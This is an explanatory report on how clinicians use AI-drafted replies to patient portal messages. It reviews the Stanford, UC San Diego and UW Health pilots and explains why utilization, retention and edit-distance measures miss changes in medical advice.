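# Clinicians' use of AI-drafted replies to patient portal messages

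## How a drafted reply reaches the clinician, and what the studies count

Patients use portals, which are secure websites and apps, to see their records, book appointments and write to their care team. Their messages go to an inbox in the electronic health record, where a physician, nurse, pharmacist or other clinician answers them. Since 2023, hospitals and clinics have used large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to draft replies. The clinician sees the draft with the patient's message and may use it, edit it or ignore it. Researchers have measured how often clinicians use the drafts, how much of the text they keep and how many errors they miss. Fewer have studied whether a draft changes the medical advice as well as its phrasing.

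### Why the inbox filled up

Portal messaging grew out of the HITECH Act, a US federal law that promoted electronic health records and, through its rules, secure messaging between patients and clinicians. Adoption began around 2010, and messaging is now the most used function of patient portals, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which covered 366 studies. Patients write to ask about symptoms, request refills and follow up on test results.

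Jane Long and colleagues at NYU Langone Health published the newest national figures in *JAMA* in June 2026. They used a research database that pools records from more than 2,000 hospitals and 47,000 clinics running software from Epic, the largest US vendor of electronic health records. AJMC's *Patient Portal Messages Outpace Office Visits* (2026) reports their finding that messages from patients rose 153%, from 0.99 per active patient per year in 2020 to 2.50 in 2025. Only 30% of patients sent at least one message in the first three months of 2025. Among those who did write, the yearly rate rose from 2.2 to 5.4 messages.

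Total message volume grew faster than the rate per patient because the number of people with an active Epic record rose from 94 million to 140 million over the same years, according to NYU Langone Health's *Digital Health Tools Are Reshaping Healthcare*. Telephone calls fell by only 6% and office visits rose by 17%, so the messages added to the existing work of calls and visits.

Clinicians do much of this extra work outside clinic hours. Robeznieks (2025), in *Phone calls stable, but patient portal messages keep piling up*, describes a study in which medical subspecialists spent 9.9% more off-hours time in the health record. Payment covers little of this work, since US billing codes apply to a portal exchange only if it involves medical decision-making and takes more than five minutes of clinician time within seven days. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’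 Electronic Communication*, a paper from researchers at UC San Diego Health, lists three remedies that health systems tried before language models: sorting by care teams, fees for messages and template replies.

### From a forum experiment to the health record

Much of the early support for having a chatbot write the reply came from a 2023 comparison. Licensed health professionals compared physicians' answers with a chatbot's for 195 questions posted to a public online forum. They preferred the chatbot's answers in 78.6% of evaluations. They rated its answers good or very good 3.6 times as often as the physicians' answers, and empathetic or very empathetic 9.8 times as often.

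Haimovich and Fazel (2026), in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, describe the limits of these numbers. The questions came without a full clinical history, professionals rather than patients rated the answers, and the chatbot's answers were much longer. Length may explain part of the empathy gap, since a physician answering strangers on a forum has little reason to write at length. The study also did not test a portal or measure health outcomes. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI*, had already listed at least six studies inside live health records among the 23 they reviewed. Haimovich and Fazel are therefore out of date when they conclude that drafting has been tested only outside clinical workflows.

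Those live studies became possible because Epic and Microsoft agreed in 2023 to build generative AI into the health record. Epic said the first use would be drafting replies in In Basket, its version of the inbox. Loma Linda University Health's *AI tool will help physicians respond to patients’ emails* reports that 51 organizations were then piloting the tool.

The best count specific to message drafts is from 2024, when *The New York Times* reported that nearly 15,000 doctors and assistants in more than 150 health systems were using them. EMARKETER's *Physicians are using genAI to respond to their patients’ MyChart messages* repeats the figure. (MyChart is Epic's patient portal.) Epic's newer figures are larger, but neither counts message drafts specifically. Epic's *Real Results Right Now* (2026) says that more than 85% of customers use "Epic AI", which includes note-writing, billing and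 much else. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) reports that more than 300 health systems use Epic's chart summaries. The number using message drafts in late 2026 is probably well above 150 health systems, but a more exact figure would be a guess.

### What happens between the patient's message and the reply

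*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes the early version of the pipeline that ran at Stanford in the summer of 2023.

The system first filtered out messages that were not in English, had an attachment or came from a proxy (someone writing on the patient's behalf), and these got no draft. A further 5% of the messages that clinicians answered had no draft because of technical limits, such as too little computing capacity. Clinicians answered 12,844 messages in total, and 9,621 of them (75%) had a draft.

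Next, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a small model Epic chose to limit cost and computing, sorted each remaining message into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork. A message that asked about both a blood test and a school form still got a single label.

The label mattered because each category triggered its own prompt, the written instructions sent to the larger model. The software added the patient's message to the prompt, along with selected items from the chart (name, age, department, allergies and so on) and, at Stanford, the last clinic note. A Dutch academic hospital in Groningen used the same four categories in 2024. Its study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, includes current medications and future appointments among the chart items. The model has no information about the patient beyond the prompt, so the reply cannot reflect last week's phone call if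 the call appears in neither the note nor the chart items.

GPT-4, the larger model, then wrote the draft. When the clinician opened the message, the draft appeared with two buttons. "Start with draft" put the draft's text into a reply the clinician could edit, and "start blank reply" opened an empty one. Nothing went to the patient until the clinician sent it.

Because the software writes drafts before anyone has decided to answer, it also writes them for messages that need no answer. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, a study in New York, reported that 80% of messages got a draft but no response. Researchers cited by TechTarget add that the draft appears even when the clinician doesn't intend to use it. A clinician can therefore read or glance at a draft without this showing up in the usage figures.

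The basic sequence is still much the same. WashU IT, the technology office of Washington University in St. Louis, says the current tool, which Epic calls ART (Augmented Response Technology), takes in the message, looks up relevant parts of the record and produces a draft. The models and the rules for which messages get a draft have changed a good deal. Slides by Snider (2026) show that Emory Healthcare in Atlanta moved from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.1 in April 2026. Emory also reworked the message categories in May 2025, began sending administrative messages straight to the staff who handle them, and limited drafts to requests for medical advice. These requests make up about 8,000 of the roughly 16,500 messages its clinical pools receive each day.

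This change in routing affects how well the early results apply today. A draft can do the least harm in reply to an administrative message, such as a request for a form. With those messages routed elsewhere, more of the remaining drafts are about symptoms and treatment. The pilots of 2023 and 2024 therefore probably had an easier mix of messages, and they used weaker models than today's.

Epic's customers also use AI drafting for messages other than replies. At Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, the software drafts comments on lab and imaging results for clinicians to review. Memorial Hermann reports more than 55,000 such messages so far. Its patients sent 32% fewer follow-up messages about results when the clinician had started from a draft. That comparison is weak evidence of an effect, because clinicians choose when to start from a draft and may do so mostly for simple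 results. A different product, Ask Emmie, answers patients' health questions directly in the portal. Sutter Health in California was the first to turn it on, in March 2026. No clinician reviews Ask Emmie's answers before patients see them, so the pilots' questions about review do not apply in the same way.

### Three measures that reports confuse

Most of what researchers know about clinicians' use of drafts comes from the audit log, the health record's time-stamped list of a user's clicks. At Stanford, Garcia and colleagues measured read time from the clinician's last view of the message to the click that began a reply, and write time from that click to sending. Because the draft is on the screen before the click, time spent weighing it counts as reading, while any typing it saves shortens write time. A pilot can therefore record longer reading and shorter writing, and whether the clinician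 saved time depends on the sum of the two.

The **utilization rate** is the share of replies with an available draft in which the clinician clicked to start from that draft. It doesn't measure what the clinician does after the click. It also depends on how the average is calculated. Garcia and colleagues calculated a rate for each clinician and took the mean, which was 20%. Dividing all the clicks by all the replies with a draft gives a lower figure, about 14%, because clinicians who answered many messages tended to use drafts less often than those who answered few.

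**Retention** is the share of the draft's text that remains in the sent message. If a draft has 100 words and the clinician keeps 25 of them, retention is 25%, however much the clinician adds. Many researchers instead report edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions it takes to turn the draft into the sent message. A clinician who keeps a whole draft and adds a paragraph has full retention but a large edit distance.

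**Near-verbatim sending** means sending a draft unchanged or with minimal edits. Each research team has to decide what counts as "minimal" and whether to calculate the rate as a share of all drafts offered or only of those the clinician started from.

Two hypothetical inboxes show how much these measures can differ. Each has 100 replies with a draft available, and every draft is 100 words long. In the first inbox, the clinician clicks "start with draft" 80 times. The clinician keeps only 20 words of the draft in 70 of those replies, mostly the greeting and the closing line, keeps 50 words in eight, and sends two drafts unchanged. In total, the clinician keeps 2,000 of the 8,000 drafted words. In the second inbox, the clinician starts from a draft only ten times and sends all ten unchanged.

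| | First inbox | Second inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with a draft available | 100 | 100 |
| Clicks on "start with draft" | 80 | 10 |
| Utilization rate | 80% | 10% |
| Retention in the drafts started | 25% | 100% |
| Near-verbatim sending, share of drafts started | 2.5% | 100% |
| Replies sent with the draft untouched | 2 | 10 |

The second clinician's patients received five times as many replies written entirely by a model, so the second inbox is more relevant to someone worried about unreviewed errors. A hospital that published only the utilization rate would call that inbox a failure and the first a success.

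### Advice and wording

None of the three measures separates a reply's decision content from its tone and wording. Decision content is the medically important part, which settles whether the patient should wait, come in, change a drug or take a test.

Suppose a patient writes that a dry cough began a week after the first dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, and asks whether to stop taking it. The draft reads: "I'm sorry the cough is bothering you. A dry cough is a common side effect of lisinopril and is usually harmless. Please keep taking it, and we can talk about alternatives at your visit next month. Let us know if you have any other questions." The third sentence contains the clinical decision, which is to keep taking the drug and wait until next month's visit to discuss alternatives.

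One clinician changes "keep" to "stop" and sends the rest as drafted. The reply retains 44 of the draft's 45 words, or 98%, so most teams would count it as near-verbatim, although it gives the opposite advice. A second clinician starts a blank reply and writes, "Annoying, but not dangerous. Stay on the tablets and we'll look at switching when I see you." This reply gives the same advice as the draft but shares almost none of its wording, and the log records no use of the draft. The clinician may have reached the advice independently or taken it from the screen, and neither the log nor a comparison of the texts shows which.

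Some researchers have begun to sort edits by what they change. Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, summarizes work by Poursoltan and colleagues, who found that messages with edits to clinical interpretation took physicians the most time each, while scheduling edits took the most time in total because they were frequent. Time spent is a rough sign of where physicians disagree with a draft or feel they must think for themselves. Scheduling edits can also involve medical judgment, as when a visit is moved from next month to tomorrow, though moving one from Tuesday to Thursday is usually just logistics.

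Whether a draft settles the decision content depends on how people treat suggestions, and researchers use three terms for this.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than one would give one's own work. In an experiment in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of the physicians.

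*Anchoring* is the influence of a first suggestion on a later judgment, even when the person is free to reject the suggestion. A clinician who reads "keep taking it" in a draft before thinking about the cough may give advice closer to the draft than one who saw only the patient's question.

A *default* is an option that is already filled in, or that takes effect if no one chooses another. A common example in medicine is the number of tablets that prescribing software enters in advance.

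A draft can act in all three ways, at different moments. While it appears beside the patient's message, it is at most an anchor, because no reply goes out unless the clinician acts. When the clinician clicks "start with draft", it becomes a default in the second sense, because each sentence is now in the reply and stays there unless the clinician deletes it. Automation bias can affect how the clinician reads the reply before sending it.

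## Stanford and UC San Diego, summer 2023: the first two pilots

Stanford and UC San Diego turned on Epic's draft replies, written by GPT-4, in the summer of 2023 and published their results the following spring. Ming Tai-Seale of UC San Diego and Christopher Sharp of Stanford are authors on both papers, but the study designs differ a good deal. Stanford gave drafts to a wide mix of clinicians, counted how often they started from one, and compared their working times and survey answers with those from before the pilot. UC San Diego included only primary care physicians and randomized who got the drafts first. It did not publish a utilization rate, but it did measure the length of replies.

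### Who started from a draft at Stanford

Garcia and colleagues invited every attending physician, advanced practice provider (a nurse practitioner or physician assistant), clinic nurse and clinical pharmacist in the primary care division and the gastroenterology and hepatology division. Anyone could opt out. Of the 197 clinicians who enrolled, the team excluded 14 who had already tried the tool, 16 who were out of the office and five nurses who did not work in a particular outpatient clinic, leaving 162. They had drafts from July 10 to August 13, and the team compared those 35 days with the 35 days from May 29 to July 2. Training consisted of an email and short presentations at staff meetings.

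The table shows how use varied by role. The last column divides the drafts started by the drafts available.

| Role | Clinicians | Drafts available per clinician | Drafts started per clinician | Average of individual rates | Started ÷ available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care physicians and advanced practice providers | 83 | 78.5 | 9.9 | 15% | 13% |
| Primary care nurses | 4 | 97.0 | 5.0 | 11% | 5% |
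| Primary care pharmacists | 8 | 17.4 | 5.1 | 44% | 29% |
| Gastroenterology physicians and advanced practice providers | 58 | 12.9 | 1.1 | 24% | 9% |
| Gastroenterology nurses | 10 | 191.1 | 45.0 | 29% | 24% |
| Everyone | 162 | 59.4 | 8.6 | 20% | 14.5% |

(The role groups add up to 163, so the team probably counted one clinician in both divisions.)

Pharmacists used drafts at the highest rate, but there were only eight of them, and they started replies from about 40 drafts in all. The ten gastroenterology nurses started from about 450, nearly a third of the pilot's total of roughly 1,390. The 58 physicians and advanced practice providers in the same division started from about 60 in total in five weeks.

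Garcia and colleagues suggest that the tool's value depends on how a group works. A comment from a physician in the San Diego pilot suggests one possible reason. The physician used drafts most when covering for colleagues, because there was less to personalize for patients the physician did not know well. Nurses who answer for a whole clinic may often be in the same position. This can't be tested with the Stanford data, which don't include how well each clinician knew the patient.

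The software also wrote about seven drafts for every one that a clinician started from, counting only messages that got a reply. Garcia and colleagues warn that generating drafts for millions of messages could be expensive, and that evidence from practice has to justify the cost.

### Why the rate is 20% or 14.5%

The 20% averages the clinicians' individual rates, while the 14.5% (8.6 drafts started out of 59.4 available per clinician) gives busy clinicians more weight.

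Suppose one physician gets four drafts and starts from two of them, while a colleague gets 150 and starts from nine. Their individual rates, 50% and 6%, average 28%, but together they started from 11 of 154 drafts, or 7%. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the physician with fewer drafts used a larger share of them.

The gap at Stanford may have arisen because roles with small inboxes used drafts more often, or because busier clinicians within each role used them less. As a rough check, if every role in the table keeps its average rate but is weighted by the number of drafts it received, the overall rate is about 19%. The mix of roles therefore explains little more than one point of a gap of nearly six, largely because the gastroenterology nurses had the fullest inboxes and also used drafts fairly often. Most of the gap comes from differences within roles. In all five roles,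 the average of individual rates is higher than the share of drafts started, so clinicians who received more drafts than others in their role tended to use a smaller share of them.

Chance doesn't explain this. A clinician with three drafts can only have a rate of 0, 33, 67 or 100%, so light users' rates vary widely, but in both directions. A more likely reason is that people who answer many messages already have quick habits and stock phrases of their own. They have also seen more drafts, including more bad ones. The published figures don't separate these explanations.

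The 20% mean describes how readily clinicians adopted the tool, and Garcia and colleagues call it remarkable for a model with no special medical training and little access to the chart. It probably overstates the typical clinician's use. The standard deviation, 27 points, is larger than the mean, which suggests that many clinicians used almost none of their drafts and a few started from most of theirs. The share of messages is a better measure of what reached patients. About 11% of all replies clinicians sent during the pilot, including those with no draft available, began from a draft.

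### Lower burden in the same time

Clinicians did not answer messages faster. The average time from last viewing a message to sending the reply was 260 seconds before the pilot and 268 seconds during it. Among the 138 clinicians who replied in both periods, reading took 6.7 seconds longer and writing 5.1 seconds longer, but neither change was statistically significant. The spread of the individual changes implies a 95% confidence interval for the total change from about 6 seconds faster to about 29 seconds slower.

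That rules out a large saving on the average reply, but clinicians may still have saved time on the few replies where they used the draft. If each of those replies had taken a minute less, the average over all replies would have fallen by only six to nine seconds, and the time spent reading unused drafts could easily have cancelled that.

Of the two groups that used drafts most, pharmacists read for about 50 seconds longer during the pilot, while gastroenterology nurses read for 50 seconds less but wrote for 40 seconds more. The nurses may have clicked "start with draft" early and checked the drafts in the reply window, where that time is logged as writing. Garcia and colleagues describe a trend toward time saved among the nurses, but the net saving was 9 seconds on replies that took about eight minutes, and the group had ten people.

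In the surveys, by contrast, average task load fell from 61.3 before the pilot to 47.3 after it, on a scale from 0 to 100. Garcia and colleagues measured it with four questions adapted from a NASA workload scale. Work exhaustion, which they used as a measure of burnout, fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 4, slightly more than if each person had moved down one step on one of the four exhaustion questions. Both changes were statistically significant, and both appeared in primary care and in gastroenterology.

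Garcia and colleagues propose that editing is less tiring than writing even when it takes as long. Some survey comments fit this, including one from a clinician who credited the drafts with taking over the translation of medical understanding into language for patients, work the clinician had not noticed doing before. More use may also have gone with more relief. Task load fell by 22 points among the pharmacists and by 21 among the gastroenterology nurses, the two groups with the highest rates of use.

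The results for physicians and advanced practice providers don't fit so well. Those in gastroenterology used about one draft each in five weeks as the starting point for a reply, yet their task load fell by 16 points. Those in primary care used nine times as many, and their load fell by only 8. The gastroenterology respondents also gave the tool a net promoter score, the percentage who would strongly recommend it minus the percentage who would not, of −19. Primary care nurses gave it −60, and their task load still fell by 11 points. Clinicians might get some relief from reading a draft without using it, but it is harder to explain why the drafts would reduce workload so much for people who, on balance, would not recommend them.

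Other factors probably lowered the scores too, but the Stanford team could not measure their effect without a control group. The first survey came before the pilot and the second in late summer, so anything else that made work lighter over those weeks would make the drafts look more helpful. Garcia and colleagues also name novelty and the Hawthorne effect, in which people behave or answer differently because they know they are being studied. The clinicians knew that their hospital was trying out a tool meant to help them. They also believed it saved time, and 12 of their 13 free-text comments about time were positive, although the log showed no saving.

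Another weakness is that only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed both surveys, and 71 of them answered the exhaustion questions both times. All ten gastroenterology nurses and seven of the eight pharmacists took part, against 37% of physicians and advanced practice providers, so the heaviest users are overrepresented. The team compared each person with their own earlier score, so missing answers can't create a drop among the people who responded. They can exaggerate the drop if clinicians who noticed no benefit skipped the second survey. If, pessimistically, the other 89 had no change, the average fall in task load across the whole group would be about 6 points, not 14.

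The drafts probably brought some relief to the nurses and pharmacists who used them often. The evidence for physicians is thin, and the true effect across the whole group is likely well below 14 points. A comparison of a different tool makes some relief more plausible. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Xi, 2026) summarizes work by Lukac and colleagues on two AI scribes, which write the visit note for the clinician. Compared with usual documentation, the scribes improved some burnout-related measures but had mixed effects on time.

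Later research on AI drafts has mostly repeated Stanford's combination of results. Guo and colleagues found inconsistent time savings across the studies they reviewed, though many clinicians felt less burdened. Overton's *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (2026) describes a retrospective study in which after-hours work did not drop. Patients' wait for an answer, a separate measure, improved by 7% over ten months at NYU Langone, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*.

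Stanford publicly claimed more than its data showed. Armitage (2024), in *AI assists clinicians in responding to patient messages at Stanford Medicine*, wrote that the drafts were reducing workload and alleviating burnout. Garcia told Armitage that lower burden was a win even without time savings, and that Stanford planned to give the tool to more clinicians within months.

### UC San Diego's waiting list

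The San Diego pilot had a control group, unlike Stanford's. Between June 16 and July 12, 2023, the team recruited 52 physicians in family medicine and general internal medicine, 43% of those it invited. It randomized 25 of them to get drafts immediately and 27 to wait three weeks. The 70 physicians in the same departments who had not volunteered got no drafts and served as a second comparison group. The team followed everyone over three periods of three weeks: before the start, while only the immediate group had drafts, and while both groups of volunteers had them.

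*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* covers 10,679 replies. The table gives the medians for each period in order, and bold marks the periods when a group had drafts.

| Median per reply | Immediate group (25) | Delayed group (27) | No drafts (70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read time, seconds | 26, **31**, **31** | 25, 29, **32** | 21, 22, 23 |
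| Reply time, seconds | 70, **60**, **65** | 71, 64, **71** | 58, 56, 60 |
| Reply length, characters | 214, **304**, **276** | 276, 252, **287** | 210, 211, 212 |

Using a statistical model that combined all three groups, the team estimated that having drafts raised read time by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%) and reply length by 17.9% (10.1% to 26.2%). Reply time, the same measure as Stanford's write time, fell by 5.9%, but the interval (−16.6% to +6.2%) includes no change. The team had planned the study to detect a 20% cut in the time spent answering messages, and the data make a cut that large in reply time unlikely.

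All of these estimates cover every reply a physician sent while the drafts were on, whether or not the physician started from one. This is the right way to measure the effect of turning the tool on across a health system, but it is less informative about the effect on replies that start from a draft.

The extra reading took only about five or six seconds per message. The team suggests that physicians were reading the draft as well as the patient's message, and may also have been checking the draft for invented facts. The data contain about ten replies per physician per week, so the added reading came to roughly a minute a week. UC San Diego's *Study Reveals AI Enhances Physician-Patient Communication* reports that physicians receive about 200 messages a week. Staff probably handle many of those, and others need no reply.

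The rise in read time is also less certain than its confidence interval suggests. In the second period, the median rose from 26 to 31 seconds in the immediate group, which had drafts, and from 25 to 29 seconds in the delayed group, which did not yet have them. The model assumes that any drift over time is the same in all three groups. The physicians who had not volunteered were the largest group and barely changed, so a drift that affected only volunteers would appear in the model partly as an effect of drafts. Volunteers may well have started to handle their inbox differently because they knew they were in a study, and the Stanford pilot could not have distinguished such a change from an effect of the tool.

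The evidence on reply length is much stronger. Length jumped in the immediate group when its drafts were turned on. In the delayed group, it fell slightly during the wait, then rose when that group's drafts were turned on. Replies from physicians without drafts stayed at about 211 characters throughout.

Hu and colleagues scored both pilots on a quality checklist with five criteria. Stanford met all five and San Diego met four. The checklist applies different criteria to different types of study, so Stanford's higher score doesn't mean that its before-and-after comparison is better evidence of cause than San Diego's study.

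### What physicians kept and what they rewrote

The San Diego paper prints drafts alongside the replies that physicians sent. In one case, the patient's knee had improved but an elbow hurt. The 103-word draft expressed pleasure about the knee, mentioned a possible x-ray or physical therapy referral, left the choice to an upcoming appointment, and explained where test results would appear. In a 59-word reply, the physician kept only the sentence about the knee, then explained that an x-ray was unlikely to show much without a recent injury and that they wanted to examine the elbow before exposing the patient to radiation. By a rough count, about a sixth of the draft's words remained.

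The San Diego team considers the draft's mention of an x-ray to be clinical advice outside its scope. However, the draft and the physician's reply agree on one decision, that the patient should come to the appointment. The physician might have given that advice anyway, because the appointment already existed, so the example can't show whether the draft influenced it.

In another case the patient had written about several things at once, including a prescription that had brought weight loss and a trip to Thailand. The draft had 160 words and the reply 173. About 70% of the draft's words survived, among them good wishes for the Fourth of July, relief that a billing problem was over, praise for the weight loss and the closing wish for safe travels. The medical parts changed:

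- The draft offered to write a prescription for the 1.75 mg dose the pharmacy had in stock, while recommending an appointment first. The physician made no such offer, raised a concern that the dose was high and could not be split, and asked what the patient thought about the risk of side effects.
- The draft promised that the physician would look through the records to see if more lab tests were needed. The physician had already looked, and wrote that none were needed before the appointment but that the patient could choose.

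The draft is written in the physician's voice, so the physician has to keep or delete the promises in it. Here the physician deleted them and wrote the advice about the drug, but kept much of the draft.

In the remaining example, the physician kept the draft's first paragraph unchanged and added a second with details specific to the patient. All three examples support the view that physicians kept the pleasantries and rewrote the substance. But the team chose the examples, and three replies out of more than ten thousand are too few to show how often physicians worked this way. Neither pilot measured how often physicians sent drafts nearly verbatim, though researchers in Wisconsin and Colorado later measured this among clinicians.

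In slides from a talk, *Automated Response Technology Integrated into EMR and Patient-Physician Communication*, Tai-Seale (2025) describes a harder case, in which a patient asked in one line for a refill of Percocet, an opioid painkiller. The draft noted that no refills remained and promised to reorder the drug and send it to the pharmacy. The clinic sent no reply. A more recent model, given the same request, wrote a draft that promised nothing and urged an appointment to discuss other ways to manage pain. The difference in advice therefore came from the software. If clinicians do take advice from drafts, replacing the model could change what patients hear even if no clinician has changed their mind.

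In another of Tai-Seale's cases, a woman wrote after her mother's suicide attempt. She asked about her mother's treatment, how to support her father, and whether she should restart an antidepressant herself. The draft was general but addressed each question. The clinic's first reply was a form message that asked her to call about her own symptoms. Two days later a nurse wrote that the clinic could not prescribe for her while she was outside California, and gave her the number of a crisis line. The draft had mentioned neither the prescribing restriction nor a crisis line, but it was still a better answer than the form message, and drafts can only be judged fairly against what clinics actually send. Tai-Seale cautions that the cases are not a representative sample.

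### What the longer replies show

Because the San Diego team randomized its volunteers and reply length tracked access to the drafts in both groups, the drafts almost certainly made the replies longer. Some of the drafts' text or style was reaching patients.

If San Diego's physicians started from a draft about as often as Stanford's clinicians did, in roughly one reply in seven, those replies would have to be two to three times their usual length to raise the average by 17.9%. That is plausible, because the two drafts printed in full had 498 and 767 characters without spaces, against a median reply of 214 to 276 characters before the pilot. But San Diego's physicians may have used drafts more often than Stanford's clinicians, or seeing a long, warm draft may have led them to write more in blank replies too. Without San Diego's utilization rate, these possibilities remain open.

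Part of the added length may be boilerplate. When a physician clicked "start with draft", the software added a sign-off with the physician's name and, by default, a disclosure: "Part of the message was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by", followed by the name. With a typical name, the disclosure alone is about 95 characters. The median reply in the immediate group grew by 90 characters in the first three weeks. The team does not say whether its length measure includes the disclosure. If it does, the disclosure could account for anywhere from a modest share to most of the increase, depending on how often physicians started from drafts.

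Christopher Longhurst, the study's senior author, argued in UC San Diego's announcement that longer messages suggest higher quality. The study did not measure the quality of replies, and other evidence makes the inference doubtful. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 30 laypeople rated their satisfaction with replies to patient messages. Hu and colleagues report that satisfaction rose with length when a clinician had written the reply, but not when AI had. Some San Diego physicians called the drafts too nice and too wordy, while others were glad to send something kinder than they would have had time to write.

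Length is also a poor measure of the medical decisions in a reply. The elbow reply was much shorter than its draft and the Thailand reply slightly longer, and in both the physician changed the medical advice. A draft could also change a decision without making the reply longer, for example by turning "try this at home" into "please make an appointment". The physicians' comments suggest that drafts are most likely to affect this kind of decision. One complained that the drafts always ended up recommending an appointment, which was little use to patients who needed urgent help. Another welcomed this because it eased the pressure to settle everything by message. If physicians followed the drafts on this point, there would be more visits, which the team did not count.

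In the survey, one physician who scored the tool 9 or 10 out of 10 also worried about "inaccuracies that I may miss due to busy workload". The pilot did not check the replies for errors. Stanford reported no adverse safety signals, but its main measures were clicks, time and survey answers, which would not reveal an error that a clinician had missed and sent.

For three weeks in the San Diego pilot, volunteers with drafts and volunteers without them answered messages in the same departments. The team compared the length of the two groups' replies, but finding out whether drafts change physicians' advice would require comparing what each group told patients.

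## Wisconsin and Colorado: rewriting the prompt, and how few drafts went out nearly unchanged

In *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers*, Afshar, Gao and colleagues (2024) compared the AI drafts shown to physicians at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, with the messages the physicians sent. Only 2.6% of the drafts went out unchanged or nearly so. The researchers also tested whether a better prompt would lead physicians to use more drafts.

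The study followed 27 physicians, about two thirds in primary care and the rest in dermatology, oncology and psychiatry. From April 30 to August 29, 2023, GPT-4 wrote their drafts from a prompt that the health system's informaticians had adapted. From August 30 to December 12, it used a new prompt. The same physicians received drafts from both prompts, and the study had no comparison group.

### How the team chose the new prompt

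The team started from a plain prompt written by an informatician and had ChatGPT paraphrase it 20 times. They kept the five versions with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. Earlier research had suggested that models do better with prompts whose wording is more predictable to them. The team then expanded each of the five prompts with three to five examples of a patient's message and a good reply.

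Next they generated five drafts from each prompt, 25 in all, and compared them with reference replies that informaticians had written to invented messages. Software turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, and calculates the cosine of the angle between two vectors, cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when they point the same way. The winning prompt averaged 99.1 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match.

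This score is probably a poor measure of the medical advice in a reply. Two polite replies about the same drug tend to have similar vectors even if only one tells the patient to stop taking it. The team also selected for resemblance to the informaticians' replies, and a busy physician may want something different from a draft.

Paraphrasing the prompt could also change the advice in the drafts. In four of the five finalists, the model was to avoid mentioning other doctors, but the fifth had the wording "Do not make referrals to other physicians". The team did not choose the fifth, though even the milder wording might make a draft less likely to suggest a specialist. The chosen prompt also had the model write as a primary care provider, whoever the patient had written to, because the health system could run only one prompt.

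### Fewer complaints and less use

Physicians could mark a draft with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Afshar and colleagues found that the share of drafts marked thumbs down fell from 12.0% under the old prompt to 8.2% under the new one. After adjusting for differences between physicians, the odds of a thumbs down were 57% lower under the new prompt.

But physicians used a smaller share of the drafts under the new prompt. The team counted a draft as used if the physician sent it to the patient after any editing. Physicians used 778 of 3,882 drafts under the old prompt (20%) and 549 of 3,723 under the new one (15%), or 17.5% overall. The team's main model, which accounts for each physician and the number of drafts each one saw, showed a significant decrease. An unadjusted test found no significant difference, and Hu and colleagues summarize the result as no change.

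Afshar and colleagues read the ratings as a sign of better drafts, and suggest that physicians had already made up their minds about the tool. The ratings could also reflect physicians paying less attention, since those who stop reading the drafts also stop rating them. Physicians neither used nor gave a thumbs down to at least 68% of drafts under the old prompt and at least 77% under the new one. The drafts may have improved as well, but the fall in thumbs-down ratings is weak evidence that they did.

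### How much the nurses added

In December 2023, 17 nurses joined the 27 physicians, and the health system gave more training. Over the next two months, the 44 clinicians used 920 of 2,573 drafts, or 35.8%. Afshar and colleagues do not split this figure by role, so the nurses' share of the rise can only be estimated.

If the physicians kept using 15% of their drafts and each nurse received as many drafts as each physician, the nurses would have had to use 69% of theirs to bring the total to 35.8%. If the nurses instead received 70% of all the drafts, they would have had to use 45%. Stanford's gastroenterology nurses, the heaviest users among the nurses there, used 24%.

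The number of drafts rose only from about 35 to 43 a day when the nurses joined. If the physicians had kept receiving as many drafts as before and using them as often, the overall rate of use could not have reached 35.8% even if the nurses had used every draft they received. So either the nurses took over many messages that physicians used to answer, or the physicians began to use drafts more often, perhaps because of the training. The nurses probably account for a good part of the rise in use, but they are unlikely to account for all of it unless they took over most of the messages.

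### What "nearly unchanged" means

Afshar and colleagues measured editing with the Damerau–Levenshtein distance, which counts single-character changes and treats a swap of two neighboring characters as one change. Turning "keep" into "stop" takes three substitutions, so the distance is 3.

The team converted distances to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the texts are identical. The usual conversion is 1 − d/L, in which d is the distance and L is the length of the longer text. They called a message nearly identical to its draft if it scored at least 0.975, similar if it scored at least 0.6666, and different below that.

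The lisinopril draft described earlier has 241 characters. Changing "keep" to "stop" reverses its advice but still gives a score of 1 − 3/241, or 0.988, which counts as "nearly identical". Leaving the advice alone and adding "Hope the new job is going well!" would give a score of about 0.89, which counts only as "similar". *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), a study of error checking, calls edit distance a superficial metric for this reason among others, and sorts errors by kind instead. Word-overlap scores, which the Groningen study used, have the same problem.

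The table uses the Wisconsin categories for both periods combined. Afshar and colleagues put unused drafts and heavily rewritten ones in a single category. The last two rows separate them by subtraction, assuming that the physician started from the draft whenever the sent message was at least similar to it.

| Message sent, compared with the draft | Drafts | Share of all 7,605 drafts | Share of the 1,327 used |
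|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 18 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Nearly identical | 184 | 2.4% | 13.9% |
| Similar | 502 | 6.6% | 37.8% |
| Used but different | 623 | 8.2% | 46.9% |
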